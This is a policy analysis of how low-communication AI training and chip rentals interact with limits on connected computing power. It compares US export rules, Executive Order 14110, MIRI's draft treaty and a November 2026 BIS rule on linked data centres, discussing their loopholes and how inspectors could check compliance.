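The slow link between pods deliberately leaves room for text, which makes it troublingly well suited to this kind of training. Sending a 32-billion-parameter model to a pod at 1 Mb/s would take almost six days, but the operator could deliver updated versions during the high-speed periods that Scher and Thiergart would allow about every 48 hours. If attempts from a model five updates old are still useful, the operator could make about 175 updates in 70 days. The same chips could make many more over fast links, but 175 large updates might still improve a model considerably.

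Generating synthetic data needs even less communication, because the model that writes the text can stay the same throughout. At the speed Scher and Thiergart assumed, a pod of 128 H100s running Llama 3.1 generates about 8,000 tokens per second. A hundred such pods would produce 4.8 trillion tokens in 70 days, a third of what DeepSeek used for V3, without any pod exceeding the cap. The pods would contribute computing power to the new model without exchanging gradients, but the developer would still have to train on the text somewhere, and a single pod might take years to get through it.

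An inspector who sees only the volume of traffic can't tell this apart from serving customers. Limiting it would require rules about how the text is used, or inspection of the text itself, which operators will resist to protect their customers' privacy.

### Whether a tighter limit would work

O'Gara and colleagues want to limit connections because leading models need high-bandwidth communication to train. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that low-communication training removes this need, but still includes fixed sets among the mechanisms for its proposed "pause button". It also recommends that an expert panel revise limits on computing power as algorithms improve. A limit on link speed would need to be revised in the same way.

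Regulators could respond by lowering the limit, and there is some room to do so. In the example model, each pod needs about 18 MB/s with 30 inner steps and Covenant-72B's compression, so a cap of 1 Mb/s would slow the run almost 150-fold. With 500 inner steps and the same compression, each pod needs only 1.1 MB/s, and the same cap would slow the run about ninefold. Epoch AI cautions that many of these techniques are untested at scale or in combination, and Lidin and colleagues say that even 100 inner steps harm quality compared with 30. A regulator can't count on these limitations lasting for the life of a treaty.

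To avoid restricting honest users, the cap must leave enough bandwidth for inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimated 1.4 MB/s of uncompressed text for 72 recent GPUs, which is already more than the 1.1 MB/s of gradients in the most aggressive version of the example. The two figures describe different models and chips, but they suggest that a cap may soon have to restrict honest users to slow training enough.

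Smaller pods would help more, because in DiLoCo each pod has to hold a complete copy of the model. Training needs much more memory than inference, commonly about 16 bytes per parameter for the parameters, gradients and optimiser state. Eight H100s, with 640 GB in total, could therefore train a model of about 40 billion parameters, and 128 could train one of about 640 billion. Operators can train larger models by moving some data into the host's memory, as Lidin and colleagues did to fit 72 billion parameters into eight B200s.

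Pluralis, another start-up, is working on this constraint by splitting the model between sites, so that no site needs all of it. The sites exchange activations, which Pluralis compresses up to 100-fold by designing the model so that the activations vary in only a few directions. Pluralis has so far shown this compression on models of about 8 billion parameters. Scher and Thiergart had assumed the same compression for a model divided by layers. According to Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article that strongly favours decentralised training, one such run in June 2026 used thousands of GPUs, including gaming cards.

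### The limits most affected

Low-communication training most weakens limits set at data-centre speeds. The US threshold of 600 GB/s is thousands of times the speed Google needed between sites. The outside speed of less than 1 GB/s that Ansari mentions for fixed sets is also too high if a whole pod may use it, because Google's simulated data centres needed only about a tenth of that.

Legal definitions of a cluster have the same weakness. Google trained its 12-billion-parameter model across four regions connected at 2 to 5 Gb/s. Those regions would have counted as separate clusters under both MIRI's draft treaty, which sets the threshold at 25 Gb/s, and the 2023 US executive order, which set it at 100 Gb/s.

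This kind of training can also get around limits on the number of peers. Covenant-72B's sites never connected to one another directly. Each uploaded its updates to commercial cloud storage and downloaded the other sites' updates from there, so a perfect map of the network would have shown about 20 seemingly unrelated customers of the same storage company. Encryption between permitted chips would prevent sites from sharing updates this way only if the host processor also couldn't export readable parameters.

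A fixed set of chips with a tight limit on all data leaving through the host works better, as does a very slow link around a small pod. Both still make it hard to train a large new model across many pods, but neither does much to hinder reinforcement learning or synthetic data generation. Inspectors would also have more places to watch. Scher and Thiergart warn that a government breaking an agreement might combine many sites of around 5,000 chips each, so inspections may have to include relatively small data centres.

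## Legal limits on total connected computing power

A law that caps the total computing power of connected chips has to define which chips count as connected. Governments and treaty drafters have used at least four definitions since 2022. The earliest depends on the space a system occupies, while later ones depend on the speed of its links or on whether its parts work together. The later definitions are generally harder to evade by rearranging equipment, but it is also harder to prove that a system meets them.

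| Text | Threshold | Approximate number of H100s | What makes the chips one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export rule, October 2022 | 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits | 1,500 | A space of 41,600 cubic feet or less |
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second | 25,000 to 101,000 | One data centre, with links of over 100 Gb/s |
| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | More than 16 H100s | 16 | One place, links of over 25 Gb/s in total, or joint work |
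| US export rule, November 2026 | More than 12,000,000 TPP | 758 | One data centre, or several that share resources and workloads |

A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. The conversions use the server version of the H100, which performs 67 trillion operations per second at 64 bits, 989 trillion at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. All three figures are theoretical maximums for the chip's matrix units.

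### A supercomputer defined by its volume

The October 2022 export rule limited both individual chips and what a Chinese buyer could build from them. Exporters needed a licence for items they knew were intended for a supercomputer in China, and KPMG's *Advanced computing and semiconductor industries* (2022) explains that applications faced a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security was concerned that China was using such machines to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles.

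The rule defined a supercomputer as a computing system with a "collective maximum theoretical compute capacity" of at least 100 petaflops at double precision (64 bits) or 200 petaflops at single precision (32 bits), "within a 41,600 ft<sup>3</sup> or smaller envelope". That is the volume of a square room with 80-foot sides and a height of 6.5 feet, about the height of a server rack.

The definition sets no minimum link speed and doesn't mention ownership. Slower links would therefore take a system outside it only if the machines no longer formed a "system". Spreading the machines out is a more effective way to stay outside the definition. The threshold equals 2.4 trillion double-precision operations per second per cubic foot, so an H100 needs 28 cubic feet to stay below it. A server with eight H100s needs 223 cubic feet, or about 34 square feet of floor at rack height, including its share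 of the aisles. Operators often put four such servers in one rack. An operator who put one in each rack and left wide aisles could fill a hall of any size without any 41,600-cubic-foot part reaching 100 petaflops. The longer cables would hardly matter, since an extra 100 metres of fibre delays a signal by half a microsecond.

This escape might fail if the "envelope" can have any shape, because an official could then draw it tightly around the racks and cables and leave out the empty space.

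The choice of arithmetic created a larger gap, because AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 had only about 2 petaflops at double precision, because NVIDIA had removed nearly all of the chip's 64-bit capacity. They had about 137 petaflops at single precision, assuming the H800 matched the H100 at that precision. The cluster therefore fell below both thresholds. The result changes if single precision includes TF32, an NVIDIA format that stores numbers in 32 bits but multiplies them with less precision. About 400 H100s would reach 200 petaflops in TF32.

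An inspector could check this definition with a list of chips, their data sheets and a measured floor plan, without tracing any cables. But the rule applied to exporters, who rarely had a floor plan of the customer's building. They needed a licence if they had "knowledge" of the intended use. KPMG notes that "knowledge" in US export law includes "an awareness of a high probability".

### The reporting threshold of 2023

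Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used network speed instead of volume to help define which clusters were covered. It told the Commerce Department to make companies report the location and total computing power of large clusters. Until the department set other conditions, a cluster qualified if its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s". The cluster also needed a theoretical maximum computing capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for training AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

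"Transitively" means that if machine A connects to B and B connects to C, all three belong to the same cluster. This is a sensible way for the law to handle switches, since chips rarely connect directly to every other chip they work with, but it doesn't help an inspector who can't tell what is on the other side of a switch.

The order didn't specify the length of the numbers in each operation, so the number of chips needed to reach its threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second varies. It takes about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits and half as many at 8 bits, or about 25,000 using NVIDIA's advertised 8-bit figure, which assumes the chip can skip zeros. NVIDIA's newer B200 can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, and at that length about 11,000 B200s would be enough. A threshold in TPP would have avoided most of this variation.

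An operator could have avoided the definition by splitting a cluster between two sites. With 50,000 H100s at each, both would have stayed below the threshold, even counting 8-bit operations, however fast the fibre between them. The order didn't define a data centre, so it was unclear whether neighbouring buildings on one campus counted as one site.

Slower links might also have avoided the order's threshold, because it was unclear whether 100 Gb/s applied to each link or to all of a machine's links combined. If it applied to each link, a server with eight adapters of exactly 100 Gb/s would not have exceeded it, even though the server could send 100 GB/s in total. Nine such servers make a pod of 72 chips that can send 900 GB/s, while the example model of 100 billion parameters needs only 40 GB/s per pod to keep its chips busy.

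Divided ownership affected who had to report. If two companies each owned half the machines in a hall and connected them, together they would have met the definition of a cluster. But the order applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster, and neither company possessed the whole cluster.

An inspector checking a report would have needed an inventory of the chips, a map of the network and the speed of every link. Link speeds are unreliable evidence because an operator can often change them in software. A port built for 400 Gb/s can run at 100 Gb/s during an inspection and return to full speed afterwards.

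### Sixteen H100s in a draft treaty

MIRI's 2025 draft treaty sets a much lower threshold than the executive order because it is meant to halt the development of more capable AI, while the order only collected information. The treaty's limit is 16 H100s, or about 253,000 TPP. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between separate machines exceed 25 Gb/s in total, or if someone has networked them to run jobs together.

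The location test closes most of the gaps in the earlier definitions. A company can keep two servers with eight H100s each in a building, but adding a third makes them a cluster, even if no cable connects them. Moving the racks apart or installing slower adapters doesn't change this. Read literally, the test also covers servers with different owners. If three unrelated companies each kept one such server in the same commercial data centre, the building would hold 24 H100s, and its operator might have to register them.

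An owner who wants to stay outside the definition therefore has to use several sites. The INTELLECT-1 training run used up to 14 sites with eight H100s each, or 112 in total. No site exceeded the limit by itself, and ordinary internet connections probably kept the traffic between them below 25 Gb/s. Google's four regions would also be separate if only link speed counted. The test of joint work would bring both runs under the treaty, because the machines in each run trained a single model.

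With newer chips, even a small site can exceed the treaty's limit. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight B200s, which together have the TPP of about 18 H100s, so each site would have exceeded the limit without connecting to any other.

An inspector can check the location test by counting chips at an address, and can estimate total bandwidth from the ports and cables. Joint work is harder to prove because it depends on what the machines were doing. The inspector would need job records from each site, or traffic records that matched the timing of a training run. A party hiding a training run is unlikely to keep honest job records. If the sites exchanged data through commercial storage, as Covenant-72B's did, the storage company would have to provide records too.

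### The rule of November 2026

The newest US definition comes from a rule about renting AI chips. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains that exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the companies operate elsewhere. Chinese developers could still rent the same chips from data centres in countries such as Malaysia. ChinaTalk, a technology policy newsletter and podcast, estimates that such arrangements supply two-fifths of China's AI computing power.

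On 15 November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule intended to ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements" in other countries. It took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it applies while the bureau collects comments. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

Under the rule, sellers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know that certain companies use, or will use, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" there, directly or through others. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) divides 12,000,000 by the H100's TPP of 15,832 and finds that 758 H100s exceed the threshold. Either 334 B200s or five NVL72 racks of the earlier Blackwell version also exceed it.

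The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the new rule formally rescinds, would have let each customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence. The new threshold is less than half that, and it applies to the computing power customers can use, not to the size of one shipment.

With 757 H100s, each running as fast as one of DeepSeek's H800s did, a company could still repeat V3's main training run in about 147 days. The threshold would therefore not have prevented a company willing to wait that long from training one of the leading models of 2024, although newer models may need far more computing.

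The rule is also broader than a limit on clusters, because the threshold applies to the total computing power that a data centre provides to all the listed companies. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rented 80 H100s from the same operator, the total of 800 would exceed the threshold, even if no customer's chips could exchange data with another's.

A separate test applies to data centres that mainly serve one such company. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the bureau interprets the 2023 rule as requiring a licence when a listed company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. If a Chinese company rents 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s, it has only 9.5 million TPP, but the 2023 rule applies because that is 60% of the total.

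### What makes data centres linked

The rule applies to "linked data centers", which some press reports, including Barik in the *Indian Express*, call "interconnected data centres". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that these are separate data centres that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". They include "digitally-linked infrastructure, not just physically-linked infrastructure", according to the rule as quoted by National Law Review. Holland & Knight interprets this as covering sites that can operate as a single pooled resource through physical or digital networking.

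None of these accounts gives a minimum link speed or a maximum distance. An operator therefore can't avoid the limit by moving racks apart, and slower links help only if the sites stop working as one. Google's four training regions would very probably count as linked, so the 2026 definition covers low-communication training better than a definition based on data-centre speeds would.

The definition is harder to apply when the customer does the linking. Suppose a Chinese company rents 757 H100s from each of eight unrelated data centres and uses DiLoCo to train one model on all 6,056. Epoch AI estimates that training across eight pods loses about a third of the computing power, which would leave the equivalent of about 4,000 H100s, enough to repeat V3's main training run in about four weeks. The sites would share a workload, so the bureau could argue that they were linked. But each operator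 would know only that a customer had rented 757 chips and was sending data elsewhere, and a company selling chips to one operator would know even less.

Dividing ownership among customers is less promising, because the rule depends on the ultimate parent and covers indirect access through intermediaries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the rule also applies when a different customer uses the chips to train or supply models for a listed company. So a Chinese developer can't avoid the rule simply by paying a Singaporean firm to rent the chips and train the model. Separate ownership of the data centres doesn't obviously help either, since the quoted definition depends on how the sites operate, not who owns them.

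Linking data centres can help an operator under the 50% test. If the data centre with 1,000 H100s joined another of the same size that had no Chinese customers, the company renting 600 would have only 30% of the combined capacity. The sources don't establish whether the bureau would count the two together, but an operator has reason to argue that it should.

The clearest way to avoid the limit is to rent chips inside the United States. National Law Review explains that chips installed in an American data centre have not been exported, so the rule as written doesn't cover them. A Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without reaching the threshold. If that data centre shares workloads with one in Malaysia, it is less clear whether the American chips would count toward the total for linked sites when a seller wants to ship more chips to Malaysia.

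### Evidence that sellers must collect

The rule relies on businesses to check one another. A seller is expected to obtain records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including checks on whether companies in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, and the seller doesn't resolve the doubt before shipping, the bureau presumes that the seller knew about a prohibited use, so sellers gain less by not asking.

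National Law Review points out that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes, for instance when an operator rents more of them to Chinese companies. The operator then needs its own licence, even if another company imported the chips. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain one.

Ownership records can help an inspector identify the customers, but they don't show whether two sites are linked. To find that out, the inspector would need the contracts for connections between the sites and the settings of the software that assigns jobs to machines. Records of which machines worked on each job would be even better. A cloud company keeps much of this information for billing and maintenance, so an honest operator could probably produce it. But the operator controls these records, and the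 published accounts of the rule mention no requirement for the equipment to attest to its connections.

Inspectors can't rely on satellites to find operators that keep no records. A data centre with 758 H100s might use around 1 megawatt, roughly a tenth of the size that Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites can reliably find. In May 2025 the bureau advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, but that filter would miss most facilities near the new threshold.

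### The burden on cloud providers

The main objection to a broad definition is that ordinary cloud services also share resources between sites. A provider may sell capacity in many countries through one account system, keep copies of customers' files in several places and move jobs when a data centre fails. If such sharing is enough to make its sites "a unified whole", a provider that rents 50 H100s to Chinese-owned customers at each of 20 foreign sites would reach 1,000 and need a licence, even if no customer had access to more than 50 chips.

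The bureau could reduce this burden by counting sites together only when one customer's job runs across them. Providers would then have to monitor jobs more closely, which many customers would dislike, and the bureau would have to trust the results. Counting sites together only when the link between them exceeds a minimum speed would be easier to check, but developers could easily evade that rule by using training methods that need little communication between sites.

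The rule also requires companies to look beyond their immediate customers. According to Holland & Knight, a seller may need a licence if it has reason to know that a data centre serves a company that provides AI models to a Chinese company. A cloud provider may know who rents its chips but not who buys the finished model. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and says the rule does not define "remote access" or the "significant" computing power for which existing data centres need a licence. The rule also has no exception for data centres that American companies operate abroad.

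Commercial recommendation systems are exempt if the chips are used for nothing else and the exporter files a report with the bureau. An online shop can therefore rent any number of chips to rank products. The exemption makes commercial sense, but it adds another question about how chips are used, since the same chips could train a language model at night.

Lawyers have also raised doubts about the bureau's authority. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that the bureau advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules. The bureau had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, which Congress has not passed, and WilmerHale sees this as a sign that the rule's legal basis is unclear. The control on selling chips to a data centre seems the most legally secure part,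 because it still concerns an export. Requiring a licence to keep renting out chips already installed is harder to reconcile with the bureau's earlier advice.

The 50% test is also contentious because the bureau says that it is only explaining what the 2023 rule always meant and that companies in violation should report themselves. Many had assumed that renting was legal. National Law Review treats the change as retroactive.

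A narrower definition would have been easy to evade. If the rule had counted each building separately, an operator could have put 750 H100s in each of several buildings and rented all of them to one customer. A customer could also have avoided a rule that counted only direct customers by renting through an intermediary. The broad definition is justified when it covers such arrangements, but much less so when it counts small, unrelated customers of a global provider together.

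### First reactions

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told ChinaTalk that the rule was good but imperfect. He said 800 H100s was a meaningful number, but that training or running leading models takes thousands of chips or far more. He called the exclusion of American data centres a "huge loophole" and predicted that Chinese demand would move from Johor in Malaysia to northern Virginia. He thinks the Commerce Department already has the authority to close this loophole.

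Julian Gewirtz, another former council official, was more worried about whether the rule would last. He noted on the same programme that President Trump seemed unaware of it shortly before a meeting with Xi Jinping, whose government wants such restrictions removed.

In China, the venture capitalist Bob Chen said the new restrictions, together with American companies' efforts to stop rivals from copying their models' output, amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* also quotes Jia Zijian, the founder of an education technology company, who said the effect on firms that build applications had been minimal. Few of them train their own models, and those that do rarely need the most powerful chips. One would expect this from a limit that leaves small users alone, but ten days after the announcement it was too early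 to know how sellers and data centres would interpret "linked".

Other analysts expect Chinese chip makers to benefit. In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, Pak quotes the economist Haishi Li, who said the rule would raise Chinese AI companies' costs and slow their work but leave the whole Chinese market to domestic manufacturers. Paul Triolo of the consultancy Albright Stonebridge told Pak that developers still prefer NVIDIA's chips and that Chinese manufacturers can't meet demand, although he thinks this could start to change in 2027.
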